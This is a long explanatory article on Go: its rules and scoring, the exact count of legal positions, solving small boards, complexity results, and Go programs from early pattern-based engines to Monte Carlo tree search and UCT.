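# The size of Go's search space, AlphaGo, and exploits against superhuman Go programs

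## The rules of Go and the ideas needed to follow its programs

Go is a board game for two players, called weiqi in Chinese and baduk in Korean. Its rules fit on half a page, but the standard board allows about 2 × 10^170 legal positions, far more than any computer could examine. For decades Go programs were much weaker than good human players. AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016 and China's Ke Jie 3–0 in 2017. It combined a learned evaluation of positions with a small amount of search, and later programs built on the same idea are stronger than any human player in ordinary games. But from 2022, researchers trained programs that beat the strongest Go programs by steering them into positions they evaluate incorrectly, and people learned to do the same themselves.

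### Stones, liberties and capture

Tromp and Taylor, in *The game of Go*, reduced the rules to ten sentences, and Go programmers often use a version of these rules. The board is a grid of 19 × 19 lines that cross at 361 points. Black and White take turns, starting with Black. On each turn, a player either passes or places one stone on an empty point. Stones never move once placed, but they can be captured and removed from the board.

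Two points are adjacent if they are neighbours horizontally or vertically, not diagonally. Stones of one colour that connect through adjacent points form a group, and the empty points adjacent to the group are its liberties. A lone stone has four liberties in the middle of the board and two in a corner. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures it and takes all its stones off the board. A group with one liberty left is in atari, meaning the opponent threatens to capture it on the next move. Because groups without liberties come off at once, a position is legal only if every group has at least one, which is the definition in MathWorld's *Go*.

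After placing a stone, a player first removes any enemy groups without liberties, then any of their own. A player can therefore place a stone on a point with no liberties if it captures something, because the capture empties a point next to it. If the stone captures nothing and leaves its own group without liberties, the move is suicide. The Tromp-Taylor rules allow suicide, but many rulesets and many programmers forbid it.

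Without a rule against it, some captures could repeat forever. Suppose Black captures a single white stone, and the capturing stone's only liberty is the point where the white stone stood. White could retake, then Black could retake, and so on. The ko rule forbids the immediate recapture. White must play elsewhere first, ideally making a threat that Black has to answer, and may then retake because the rest of the board has changed. Superko is a broader rule that bans any move recreating an earlier position of the whole board, though the difference almost never matters in human games. According to the documentation of KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, the written Chinese rules appear to contain superko, but Chinese tournaments normally use the simple ko rule.

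### Counting the score

Two consecutive passes end the game. Under area scoring, each player counts their own stones on the board plus the empty regions that border only their colour. The University of Alberta's *Tromp-Taylor go rules explained* gives an example on a board two points high and three wide. Black has stones on both points of the middle column, White has one stone in the left column, and the other three points are empty. The two points on the right border only Black, so Black has 2 + 2 = 4. The empty point on the left borders both colours and counts for neither player, so White has 1, and Black wins by 3.

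But White cannot save the white stone. Its only liberty is the empty point beside it, where White cannot play without suicide and Black can play to capture. Human players would agree that the stone is dead, remove it and score the board 6–0. A program that follows the ten rules literally counts every stone still on the board after the second pass as alive, so Black has to use a move to capture the stone before passing. Under area scoring, that move does not lower Black's score, because the new stone fills a point that Black would have counted anyway.

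Japanese rules use territory scoring instead, in which each player counts the empty points they surround and subtracts the stones they have lost. The American Go Association's rules describe both methods, which usually give results within a point of each other.

Black moves first, which is an advantage, so White receives compensation points called komi, often 7.5 on the full board. The half point rules out ties. When the players differ in strength, the weaker one can take Black and place two or more handicap stones before White's first move. A two-stone head start is worth about 17 points, according to a report in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报 on a match between a top professional and KataGo (*韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*, 2026).

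### Life and death

Much of the skill in Go lies in telling which groups the opponent can capture. Here is a black group in the corner of a larger board, with White all around it:

```
3   W  W  W  W  .
2   B  B  B  B  W
1   .  B  .  B  W
    a  b  c  d  e
```

The six black stones form one group whose only liberties are a1 and c1. White must fill both to capture it. A white stone at a1 has no liberties and captures nothing, since Black still has c1, so the move is suicide. The same is true at c1. White would have to play both points in one turn, which the rules do not allow. Enclosed spaces like a1 and c1 are called eyes, and a group with two eyes cannot be captured.

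A Black group with only one eye can still be captured. White can fill all the liberties outside the group and then play inside the eye, which is legal because that stone captures the group. When two such groups surround each other, the outcome often depends on which side runs out of liberties first.

Without the black stone at b1, the group has a row of three empty points. Black can restore the two eyes by playing at b1, but if White plays there first, Black can no longer make two eyes and White can eventually capture the group. Players call a group alive if its owner can save it even when the opponent moves first, and dead if its owner cannot save it even by moving first. This group is unsettled, because its survival depends on who moves first. Dead stones generally stay on the board until the end of the game, since capturing them early wastes a turn.

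Calling a group alive normally assumes that its owner will answer attacks correctly. KataGo's rules also define a stricter category, the pass-alive group, which the opponent could not capture even with unlimited consecutive moves. The group in the diagram is pass-alive. A short algorithm by David Benson finds such groups with certainty, but for most questions of life and death in a real game, the player has to work through the possible moves and replies.

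### The game tree and minimax

The possible continuations from a position form a game tree. The current position is the root, and each legal move is a branch to a new position, which has branches of its own. If a program could follow every branch to the end of the game, it could count the final scores and work backwards to find the best move. When it has to stop sooner, it needs an evaluation, which is an estimate, made without playing the game out, of who will win from the position it has reached and sometimes by how much.

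Minimax is the rule for working backwards by assuming that the player to move at each position picks their best move. Suppose Black is choosing between three moves, White has two replies to each, and the evaluations give Black's final lead in points.

| Black's move | Lead after reply 1 | Lead after reply 2 | Lead if White replies best |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +20 | −8 | −8 |
| B | +3 | +5 | +3 |
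| C | +30 | −15 | −15 |

Move C could lead to the best result for Black in the table, but White will not choose the reply that allows it. So Black plays B and expects to win by 3.

Takizawa (2024), in *Semi-Strongly Solved*, writes the rule as a formula. The value V of a finished position p is its score. For any other position,

V(p) = max over legal moves m of −V(p after m),

where V is always the value for the player about to move. The minus sign is there because one player's gain is the other's loss. After move B, White chooses between −3 and −5 and takes −3, which is +3 for Black.

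The quality of minimax's choice depends on the accuracy of the evaluations it starts from. If the +3 under move B is wrong and Black actually loses by 40 from there, minimax still selects B. Searching further along that branch may reveal the mistake, if the search goes deep enough and the later evaluations are more accurate.

### What it means to solve a game

When every branch ends in an exact score rather than an estimate, minimax gives the true value of the game. Researchers distinguish several degrees of solving a game. In a weak solution, they know the result of best play from the opening position and have a strategy that secures it. In a strong solution, they know the result and the best move for every position that legal play can reach.

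Connect Four has a strong solution in the form of an 89.6-gigabyte table that gives a win, draw or loss for every position. To build it, Böck (2025), in *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 ConnectFour on Consumer Grade Hardware*, first generated all the positions that can arise after each number of moves, then started from the full boards and passed the results back one move at a time. The computation took 47 hours on one processor core. Checkers and Othello have only weak solutions; *Strongly Solving 2048 4x3* (2025) cites both solutions and lists Go among the unsolved games.

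A weak solution of checkers guarantees a draw from the start, but it need not contain the best move in positions its own strategy would never enter, and it may not take full advantage of an opponent's blunder. A strong solution covers every position and requires far more computing resources. When Takizawa tried to list every reachable position of Othello on a 6 × 6 board, the storage ran out after more than 4 × 10^12 positions.

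Researchers have weakly solved Go on very small boards. The value of a board is Black's winning margin under best play, before komi. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (Kharma and Schintke, 2026) proves that on the 5 × 6 board Black wins if komi is 3.5 and White wins if it is 4.5, so the value is 4. On 5 × 5 the value is 25, so Black ends up with the entire board. On a 192-thread machine, the 5 × 5 proof took about a minute and a half, and the two proofs for 5 × 6 took almost nineteen hours. The work grows roughly tenfold for every two or three points added to the board. Kharma and Schintke estimate that 6 × 6 would take at least fifty days and consider it out of reach without a substantially better method.

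Their results also include a rare case in which the ko rule changes the score. Under the simpler rules of earlier solvers, Black captures everything on the 4 × 7 board and wins by 28. Under superko, Black wins by only 12 because White can keep a group alive. To capture that group, Black would have to retake a stone, which superko forbids because it would recreate an earlier position.

### Neural networks

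On a board of 361 points, a program has to rely on estimates. Some earlier programs made these estimates by playing random games to the end. Since AlphaGo, the strongest programs have used neural networks.

A neural network is a very long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Its input is a set of numbers that describe the board. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple operation, such as replacing negative sums with zero, before passing them to the next layer. The output might be a probability for each move or an estimate of the chance of winning. According to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), KataGo's input consists of 22 yes-or-no features for each point, such as whether a stone is there and what colour it is, plus 19 numbers for the game as a whole, including the ruleset. The weights start out more or less random. To train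 the network, a computer runs it on an example with a known answer, such as a position from a finished game whose winner was recorded, and measures the error. It then calculates how a small change to each weight would affect that error, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. After millions of repetitions, the outputs are usually good on new positions that resemble the training examples, but the procedure doesn't guarantee good outputs on other positions.

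Networks also differ in how they combine information from different parts of the board. In a convolutional network, the usual design for Go since AlphaGo, each layer updates every point using only that point and its close neighbours, typically a 3 × 3 square, with the same weights everywhere on the board. With a 3 × 3 square, information travels one point per layer, so a stone on one edge needs 18 layers to influence the result at the opposite edge. In a transformer, a design that researchers first developed for language, each point draws on every other point within a single layer, through an operation called attention. The network calculates from the position how much weight to give each of them.

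This matters for groups that stretch across the board. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) examined a game with a circular pattern of stones and found that the attention from one point concentrated on the white stones that survived to the end, though they were scattered over the whole board. The paper describes such stones as extremely hard for convolutional networks to recognise. Even so, *Vision Transformers for Computer Go* (2023) still described transformers as relatively untapped in Go, and KataGo did not release a major transformer-based design until the summer of 2026. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the commercial Go analysis service AI Sensei, credits that design with fewer misreadings of complicated fights.

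### Elo ratings

Comparisons of playing strength mostly use Elo ratings, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess. If a player's rating is d points above the opponent's, then

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, so in Go, where a half-point komi rules out draws, a player's expected score is the probability of winning. For a gap of 200 Elo points, 10^(−200/400) is about 0.316, so the stronger player should win with probability 1/(1 + 0.316), or about 76% of games. With a gap of 400 points, the stronger player should win ten games for every loss, or about 91%. After each game the winner gains points and the loser drops some, and the change is larger when the result is more surprising.

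Ratings are only comparable within the pool of players whose games produced them. The formula also depends only on the gap between two ratings. If Anna is 200 points above Ben and Ben is 200 above Carla, the formula predicts that Anna will beat Carla 91% of the time, whatever their styles. No single rating can describe a player who loses to nearly everyone but reliably beats one very strong opponent.

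## Counting Go's positions, 1992 to 2016, and why exhaustive search is impossible

Each of the 361 points on a full-size Go board can be empty, black or white, so there are 3^361 ≈ 1.74 × 10^172 ways to fill it. Most of these arrangements are illegal because at least one group has no liberties. In September 1992, in a discussion on the newsgroup rec.games.go, Achim Flammenkamp estimated the number of legal arrangements by simulation, a method that fills a board at random many times and checks each result. He estimated that about 1.2% of arrangements are legal, or 2.089 × 10^170. The exact number, first computed in the winter of 2015–16, is less than half a percent lower.

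### The 2 × 2 board by hand

A 2×2 board has 3^4 = 81 arrangements. The 2^4 = 16 arrangements with stones on all four points are illegal because no group has a liberty.

When there are three stones and the top right corner is empty, the stones at top left and bottom right both touch the empty point. The stone at bottom left doesn't, so it has a liberty only if at least one of the other two stones is the same colour. Both are the opposite colour in 2 of the 8 colourings, which are therefore illegal. Since any of the four corners can be empty, this makes another 4 × 2 = 8 illegal arrangements.

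A 2×2 board has 81 possible arrangements of black stones, white stones and empty points. The 16 full boards are illegal because no group has an empty point next to it. Eight arrangements with three stones are also illegal, because the stone diagonally opposite the empty point has only enemy stones next to it. Every arrangement with two stones or fewer is legal, because each stone touches an empty point. That leaves 81 − 16 − 8 = 57 legal positions, or about 70%.

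### Counting with border states

Checking arrangements one at a time works only on very small boards. By 1994 programmers had counted 1,840,058,693 legal positions on the 4 × 5 board this way. The 5 × 5 board would have taken about a week, and the 6 × 6 board more than 10,000 times as long. Les Fables explained a much faster method on rec.games.go in 2000, and Tromp and Farnebäck (2016), in *Combinatorics of Go*, developed it into an algorithm that could handle the full board.

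The method is a form of dynamic programming, which saves work by reusing the stored results of smaller problems. The computer fills the board one point at a time, going down each column in turn. Partway through, the most recently filled point in each row forms a border between the filled and unfilled parts. To know which completions are legal, the computer needs the colour of each border point, whether each border stone's group already has a liberty, and which of the stones without liberties are connected to each other. These facts make up the border state.

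If two partly filled boards have the same border state, exactly the same completions are legal for both. The computer therefore stores only the number of boards that share each border state. It immediately discards any board with a group that has no liberty and no longer touches the border, because that group can never gain one.

The arithmetic is easiest to follow on a board one point high, where the border is a single point. Let E be the number of arrangements so far that end in an empty point, S the number that end in a stone whose group has a liberty, and N the number that end in a stone whose group has none yet. Adding one more point gives new counts:

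E′ = E + S + N

S′ = 2E + S

N′ = S + N

An empty point can follow anything, which explains the first line. A new stone of either colour has a liberty if it follows an empty point or extends a group that already has a liberty. It has no liberty yet if it extends a group without one or follows an enemy group that has one. A stone that follows an enemy group without a liberty would seal that group in, so the computer drops the arrangement.

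| Points filled | E | S | N | Legal if the board ends here (E + S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 8 | 4 | 15 |
| 4 | 19 | 22 | 12 | 41 |

Like the 2 × 2 board, the 1 × 4 board has 81 arrangements, but only 41 of the 1 × 4 arrangements are legal. A computer counting the legal positions on a one-row board only has to carry three numbers forward, however long the row is.

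Taller boards have many more border states, partly because each state must record which stones are connected. Two white stones on the border may belong to one group that runs around behind a black stone, in which case a liberty for either saves both. These connections can't cross on a flat board, so they nest like brackets, and the program can describe each border point in three bits. If two states that differ only by swapping the colours count as one, a board of height 19 has up to 363 billion border states, which is a lot to store but far fewer than 10^170.

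### The exact count

Going from 18 × 18 to 19 × 19 adds 37 points, which multiplies the number of arrangements by 3^37 (about 4.5 × 10^17). The work of counting with border states grows much more slowly, because it depends mainly on the board's height rather than its area. Shotwell (2016), in *John Tromp and the Big Numbers of Go*, puts the increase at about fivefold per added line. The 17 × 17 count took over 8,000 processor-hours in 2006, the 18 × 18 count over 50,000, and the 19 × 19 count over 250,000.

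The last of these ran from March to December 2015 on computers in Princeton and a commercial cloud server, and it read and wrote about 30 petabytes of data. Tromp split the computation into nine independent jobs (*The Number of Legal Go Positions*, 2016). Each job kept only the remainders of its counts after division by a different number just below 2^64, so no count needed more than 64 bits. The Chinese remainder theorem then recovers the full answer from the nine remainders. In the same way, 17 is the only positive whole number below 35 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5 and of 3 when divided by 7. The technique also exposes errors, because a small mistake in one remainder would produce a very different total.

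Tromp announced the result on 22 January 2016. It has 171 digits and begins 208168199381979984699.

| Board | All arrangements | Legal positions | Share legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 8.47 × 10^11 | 414,295,148,741 | 48.9% |
| 9 × 9 | 4.43 × 10^38 | 1.04 × 10^38 | 23.4% |
| 13 × 13 | 4.30 × 10^80 | 3.72 × 10^79 | 8.7% |
| 19 × 19 | 1.74 × 10^172 | 2.08 × 10^170 | 1.2% |

Tromp and Farnebäck also found a formula for the number of legal positions L on a board of m × n points:

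L(m, n) ≈ 0.8506 × 0.9655^(m+n) × 2.9757^(mn).

Each added point multiplies the number of arrangements by 3, but the number of legal positions by only about 2.9757. The formula's middle factor corrects for the edges, where stones have fewer neighbours and so fewer chances of a liberty. Tromp and Farnebäck proved that the growth per point approaches a fixed value, but the full formula depends on an unproved conjecture about how quickly its errors shrink. In practice, it is within 0.01% of the exact count on 5 × 5 and matches it to more than twelve digits on 13 × 13.

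An exact count is possible because legality in Go is easy to check. Any arrangement in which every group has a liberty can arise in a game, since one player can keep passing while the other places stones. In chess, it can be very hard to tell whether legal moves can lead to a given position. Tromp and Farnebäck could cite only an upper bound of 4.5 × 10^46 chess positions, which is less than the number of legal Go positions on a 10 × 10 board.

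Few of the 2 × 10^170 positions look like a real game. In a typical position, about a third of the points are empty, and black and white stones are scattered at random over the rest.

### Positions and games

A position is an arrangement of stones at one moment, while a game is a whole sequence of moves, and there are far more games than positions. Jasiek (2016) stresses in *AlphaGo and the Standard Mistake in Research and Journalism* that the number of legal positions on a 19 × 19 board is known exactly, but the number of games is known only to within very wide bounds.

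Under superko, a game is a path that starts at the empty board and never visits the same position twice. The colours don't have to alternate, because a player can move twice in a row if the opponent passes. A two-point board has five legal positions: the empty board, and a single stone of either colour on either point. If both players pass immediately, that is one game. Stopping after one stone gives four more. The opponent can also capture that stone by playing on the other point, which gives another four. After that, every move would recreate an earlier position, so there are nine games.

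The numbers then grow quickly. The 1 × 3 board has 15 positions and 907 games, and the 2 × 2 board has 57 positions and 386,356,909,593 games.

For 19 × 19, Tromp and Farnebäck proved that the number of games is below 10^(10^171). Walraet (2016), in *A Googolplex of Go Games*, proved that it is above a googolplex, 10^(10^100). His proof describes a family of extremely long games that work like a mechanical counter. Black's stones in one half of the board encode a binary number, in a pattern that has not appeared before. As long as that pattern stays in place, the players can move freely in the other half without repeating any position from before it formed. White's stones in the other half then encode a number, which frees Black's half for the next one, and so on. Three points in the middle of the board show which player's number is currently in use.

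Walraet then runs a smaller counter inside each free half, and a still smaller one inside the corners. A more compact code that uses empty, black and white points raises the lower bound on the length of the longest game to 9.6 × 10^104 moves. Since players can vary the order of their moves at each stage, the number of different games is exponential in that length.

Nobody would play such a game, in which one player passes for long stretches while the other fills half the board with stones that are about to be captured. Walraet mentions a common estimate of 10^800 ordinary games, which assumes 400 moves per game and an average of 100 legal choices per move.

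### The energy needed to list every position

A strong solution of Go would need at least one bit of information for every position, to record whether the player to move wins. Physics sets a minimum energy for handling that much information. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature. Suppose a computer overwrites one bit for every legal position and runs at 2.7 K, the temperature of the radiation that fills empty space. Then

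energy per bit = 1.38 × 10^−23 × 2.7 × 0.693 ≈ 2.6 × 10^−23 J

total energy = 2.08 × 10^170 × 2.6 × 10^−23 ≈ 5.4 × 10^147 J.

The total energy of the observable universe is roughly 3 × 10^71 J, counting all mass as energy (E = mc²) and including dark matter and dark energy. The computer would need about 2 × 10^76 times as much.

Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, so a computer that never overwrote anything could in principle avoid it. But it would have to keep all 2 × 10^170 bits. The observable universe has about 10^80 atoms, so each atom would have to store about 10^90 bits.

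The energy limit would not rule out a list of all the positions on a 9 × 9 board. At the same temperature, 10^38 bits would require at least 2.7 × 10^15 J, about a month's output from a large power station. Storing the bits would be harder, because even at one bit per atom the memory would use almost 5 billion tonnes of silicon.

### Alpha-beta pruning

This calculation rules out a table of every position on the full board, but not a weak solution, which only needs to prove the result from the empty board and can leave out most positions.

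The classic way to leave them out is alpha-beta pruning, which gives the same answer as minimax with less work. In the previous section's minimax example, Black could guarantee a win by 3 points by playing B. Suppose a program has already found this and then considers move C. The first reply it tries leaves Black 15 points behind. White's other replies might be even worse for Black, but the program doesn't need to check them, because C is already worse than B. As it searches, the program updates two bounds, called alpha and beta. Alpha is the score that the player to move can already guarantee, and beta is the most that the opponent will allow.

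The saving depends on the order of the moves. If the program had first tried the reply to C that leaves Black 30 points ahead, it would have had to look at the other one as well. In 1975 Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore worked out the best case. If every position has b legal moves and the search looks d moves ahead, there are b^d possible lines. When the program always tries the best move first and d is even, alpha-beta pruning examines only

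2b^(d/2) − 1

of them. With ten moves per position and a depth of four, that is 199 lines instead of 10,000.

The exponent is halved because a proof that Black can win needs only one good move for Black at each turn, but has to cover every possible move by White. The choices therefore multiply only on every other turn. *Expected Work Search* (Randall, Müller and colleagues, 2024) describes a solver built around this difference between the players. The solver estimates how likely each move is to win and how much work it would take to prove that, and starts with moves that seem easy to prove.

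Even in the best case, the reduction only cuts the estimated 10^800 ordinary games on the full board to about 10^400 lines, which is still too many to search. The best case also requires the program to know the best move before it searches, so even for an exact proof, the amount of computation depends on how well the program guesses.

Kharma and Schintke measured this effect in their solver, which guesses the winner of each new position with a simple formula based on 14 features, such as the number of stones and liberties on each side. They fitted the formula to positions the solver had already proved. Without these guesses, the solver did 4.7 times as much work on their test positions. The guesses only determine what the solver looks at first, so a bad guess can slow the proof but can't make it wrong.

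### What solving a small board costs

In 2003, van der Werf, van den Herik and Uiterwijk's program MIGOS solved the 5 × 5 board in 2.7 hours using alpha-beta search (*Solving Go on small boards*). By 2009, van der Werf and Winands had reduced the time to less than 15 minutes, with 603 million visits to positions in the game tree (*Solving Go for Rectangular Boards*). The 5 × 5 board has 414 billion legal positions, so the search visited fewer than 0.15% of them.

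Besides pruning, MIGOS kept a table of positions it had already searched, so it could reuse a result when a different order of moves led to the same stones. It treated rotated and mirrored positions as identical. It also used an extended version of Benson's algorithm to recognise safe groups and territory, so it could often determine the result long before the end of the game.

Even a board with few positions can require a long proof. A line of 12 points has only 141,209 legal positions by Tromp and Farnebäck's method, but Kharma and Schintke's solver needed 1.5 billion steps to prove one of the two bounds on the game's value under superko. Play on such a narrow board consists mostly of captures and recaptures, and under superko the legality of a recapture depends on which positions have occurred before. The solver therefore had to return to the same positions thousands of times with different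 histories.

The effect of history also explains why 5 × 5 Go took so much longer to solve under superko. Randall and colleagues first did it in 2024, and the solution took 5.25 hours. Kharma and Schintke then found a quick test for whether a proof from one history remains valid in another. The test reduced the steps their solver needed for the 3 × 7 board from 664 billion to 112 million.

As of October 2026, the largest boards with computer proofs have 30 points. Besides 5 × 6, Kharma and Schintke solved 3 × 10, where Black wins by 8, and 2 × 15, where Black wins by 6, both under superko. Van der Werf and Winands had shown only that Black wins by at least 6 on 3 × 10, and two months of search had failed to give an upper limit. The largest solved square board is still 5 × 5.

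Human analysts had tried some of these boards earlier and made serious mistakes. They believed that Black wins by 5 points on 3 × 7, but van der Werf and Winands proved that Black can capture everything and win by 21. Their program also found the 5-point win when it searched 23 moves ahead, and it found nothing better until it reached 39 moves, when it found the 21-point win. On 4 × 7, the published human answer was 4 points, but the correct value under the program's rules was 28.

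In 2009 van der Werf and Winands expected alpha-beta programs to solve 6 × 6 Go within five years. Müller (2024), in *Revisiting Coexistence by Seki (雙活) in the Game of Go (圍棋)*, still lists solving it as a goal. One obstacle he describes is seki, a standoff in which black and white groups share liberties that neither side can fill without losing its own stones. Both groups survive, although they may not have two eyes. Programs can recognise two-eyed groups without search, but they usually need search to recognise seki. In one 4 × 4 position where a human sees the seki at a glance, Müller's program had to search six moves ahead and evaluate 438 positions.

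The strongest programs can suggest good play on boards larger than 6 × 6, as in KataGo's opening books for 7 × 7 to 9 × 9, but their suggestions are not proofs.

Results on small boards give a better idea of the work needed to solve 19 × 19 than the number of positions does. If a proof needed only the square root of that number, it would cover about 1.4 × 10^85 positions. Landauer's minimum would then be 3.7 × 10^62 J, which is less than the energy of the observable universe but equivalent to the entire mass of about 2 × 10^15 suns. Actual proofs have been much less efficient. The square root for 5 × 5 is about 640,000, and MIGOS needed roughly a thousand times that many visits in 2009.

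Kharma and Schintke observed that the number of steps grew about tenfold for every two or three added points. If that growth continued from 30 points to 361, searching the full board would take more than 10^120 steps. Extrapolating that far is very unreliable, but the estimate would have to be too high by dozens of orders of magnitude for exhaustive search to be practical.

### What complexity theory proves

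Complexity theory studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with its size. For Go, the problem is to decide whether the player to move can win from a given position on a board of n × n points. In 1980 David Lichtenstein and Michael Sipser proved that this problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, such as n² or n³ bits, however long the computation takes.

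In 1983 J. M. Robson proved that Go with the basic ko rule is EXPTIME-complete, which places it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve in exponential time. So no algorithm can solve Go on boards of every size in polynomial time. This result doesn't depend on an unproved assumption such as P ≠ NP.

Tromp and Farnebäck also cite proofs that Go endgames are PSPACE-hard and that ladders are PSPACE-complete. In a ladder, one player chases a group across the board by repeatedly putting it in atari.

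All these theorems are about growth as n increases without limit, so they give no figure for n = 19. A fixed-size board has finitely many positions, so under basic ko a finite table could hold the right answer for each, and a program could look up any answer in a fixed amount of time. Nobody could build a table that large, but the theorems do not rule out a much shorter program that gives the same answers.

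They also concern the hardest positions on the board, including artificial ones that researchers construct to imitate logic problems. The empty board might be easier. Without komi, White can't have a winning strategy on a board of any size, and proving this takes no search. If White had one, Black could pass on the first move and use it as the second player. Black can therefore at least tie on 19 × 19 without komi, but nobody has proved whether Black wins with best play, or by how many points.

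## Go programs before deep learning, 1968 to 2015

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, using alpha-beta search and a quick evaluation of the positions where the search stopped. Programmers had tried the same method in Go since the 1970s, but no program beat a professional on the full board without a handicap until 2015.

### Why the chess method failed

A Go player has about 200 legal moves in a typical position, and a chess player has 37, according to *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go*, a 2012 review of the methods that replaced alpha-beta search in Go. Looking four moves ahead therefore means considering about 1.6 billion lines of play in Go and 1.9 million in chess.

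Evaluating positions was a bigger obstacle than the number of moves. Bouzy and Cazenave (2001) pointed out in *Computer Go* that programs also played badly on a 9 × 9 board, where Go has fewer positions than chess and a smaller game tree. They attributed this weakness to evaluation. A chess program gets a useful estimate by adding up the values of each side's pieces. In Go, the number of stones is a poor guide, because a group's worth depends on whether it lives. Under area scoring, a living black group of ten stones adds 10 points to Black's score. If the group dies, White gets those points instead, so one wrong judgement changes the estimated margin by at least 20 points.

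The simplest evaluation is the area score of the current board, dead stones included. This score is correct once the players have captured all the dead stones, but human players stop long before that, after roughly 250 moves on the full board. In Bouzy and Cazenave's experiments, a program that relied on this score had to play about 720 moves before the score was correct, which is further than any search could look ahead.

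Go programs therefore had to judge life and death in the middle of the game. Bouzy's program Indigo ran small searches to find stones that the opponent could not separate, and treated them as one group. It estimated how many eyes each group could make, how much room the group had to escape and how it compared with neighboring enemy groups. If a group failed every test, Indigo counted its stones as the opponent's and assessed the board again. Indigo thus did much of its searching to evaluate a single position.

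### Patterns and local reading

According to the British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs*, Albert Zobrist probably wrote the first Go program in 1968, and it could barely beat a beginner. It estimated territory with an influence function, which gives each stone an influence that weakens with distance and is positive for Black and negative for White. In David Fotland's Many Faces of Go, a leading program of the 1990s, the influence is proportional to 1/distance. A point two steps from a black stone and four steps from a white one gets 1/2 − 1/4 = +1/4, which favours Black.

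Influence is misleading if it comes from stones about to die. GNU Go, an open-source program first released in 1989, determines which strings of stones are tactically stable before it calculates influence, according to its manual. Programmers also added collections of patterns that suggested moves in common situations.

Amateur ranks run from about 30 kyu for a beginner up to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan upwards. Each rank is worth one handicap stone. Professionals have a separate dan scale. Before 2006, the strongest programs of the older type, such as Many Faces of Go, reached about 6 kyu on KGS, an online Go server.

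Programs could already do much better on small, closed problems. Thomas Wolf's GoTools solved life-and-death problems meant for 5-dan amateurs and found an error in a published problem collection. But GoTools only worked when a wall of stones completely enclosed the problem and left thirteen or fewer empty points, which rarely happens in a real game.

Players who knew a program's weaknesses could beat it even after giving it a very large handicap. Handtalk, which won most of the major computer tournaments of the mid-1990s, earned a Japanese 3-kyu diploma by beating human players. In 1998 the professional Janice Kim beat it after giving it more than twenty stones, and the researcher Martin Müller beat Many Faces of Go after giving it twenty-nine. These handicaps were much larger than expected from the programs' ranks, so a rank from ordinary games was a poor guide to how a program would do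 against someone who set out to exploit it.

The Ing Foundation in Taiwan offered more than a million US dollars for a program that could beat trainee professionals without a handicap. When the sponsorship ended in the early 2000s, programs had won only the smaller prizes for games with at least eleven handicap stones.

### Random games

A program can avoid judging life and death if it plays the game to the end and counts the score. Brügmann tried this with random moves in *Monte Carlo Go* (1993). His program Gobble played hundreds of random games from the current position, averaged the scores of the games in which each move appeared, and gradually favoured the moves with the best averages. Brügmann gave it only the rules and an instruction not to fill its own eyes. Without that instruction, random players would keep destroying their own living groups.

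Ten thousand random games from an empty 9 × 9 board were enough to show that the centre is worth more than the corners. Black finished about 5 points ahead on average in games where it was the first to occupy the centre point, compared with between 1 and 2 points for the corners. Gobble played at about 25 kyu, a little better than a human beginner.

The method needs many games because the error in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of games played. Coulom estimated in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search in Crazy Stone* that it takes about 10,000 games to measure one move's winning rate to within 0.01. Comparing 200 moves that precisely would take two million games per turn.

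Playing more random games cannot correct a second kind of error. Suppose a black move loses to one of White's 50 replies and wins against the other 49. White needs only that one reply, so the move is bad. But if White replies at random and both sides play correctly afterwards, Black wins 98% of the games. The Chessprogramming wiki's *UCT* describes this flaw, and Brügmann saw it in Gobble, which made pointless threats against safe white stones because White failed to answer them in some of its random games.

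### Monte Carlo tree search

Rémi Coulom combined random games with a growing game tree in his 2006 paper *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*. His program, Crazy Stone, kept statistics for each position near the root and played more random games from the moves that looked best. Moves with poor early results became less likely to be tried again, whereas earlier programs had discarded them permanently and sometimes lost good moves that way.

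Coulom also studied how to calculate a position's value from the results of its moves. Taking the highest average among the moves, as minimax would, works badly when there are few games, because the move with the best average has usually just been lucky. On a 9 × 9 board, this method overestimated a position's value by 37 points on average after 128 games, while the plain average of all the games was about 3 points too low. After 262,144 games, both errors were well under a point. Crazy Stone used a mixture of the two methods.

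That same year Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, published a simpler rule with a mathematical guarantee. They treated each choice of move like a gambler's choice between slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler has to divide the plays between the machine that has paid best so far and others that might turn out to be better. Their method, UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees), selects the move with the highest value of

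average result + c·√(ln N / n).

The average result is the share of wins for the player choosing the move, n is the number of visits to that move, and N is the number of visits to the position. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty that shrinks as a move receives more visits and slowly grows while the search tries other moves. The constant c sets the size of the bonus.

Each visit has four steps:

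1. Selection: starting from the current position, the program follows the move with the highest score at each position until it leaves the stored tree.
2. Expansion: it adds the new position to the tree.
3. Simulation: it plays a random game, called a playout, from there to the end.
4. Backing-up: it adds the result to the statistics of every move along the path.

Suppose Black has three moves, the search has made 150 visits, and c = 0.5.

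| Move | Wins / visits | Average | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 / 100 | 0.600 | 0.112 | 0.712 |
| B | 22 / 40 | 0.550 | 0.177 | 0.727 |
| C | 4 / 10 | 0.400 | 0.354 | 0.754 |

C has the worst average but the highest score, because ten visits are too few to rule it out. If Black loses the next playout, C's record becomes 4 wins in 11 visits and its score falls to 0.701. B then has the highest score, 0.727, and gets the next playout. If Black loses that one too, A moves just ahead of B and gets the next visit. When time runs out, the program typically plays the move with the most visits.

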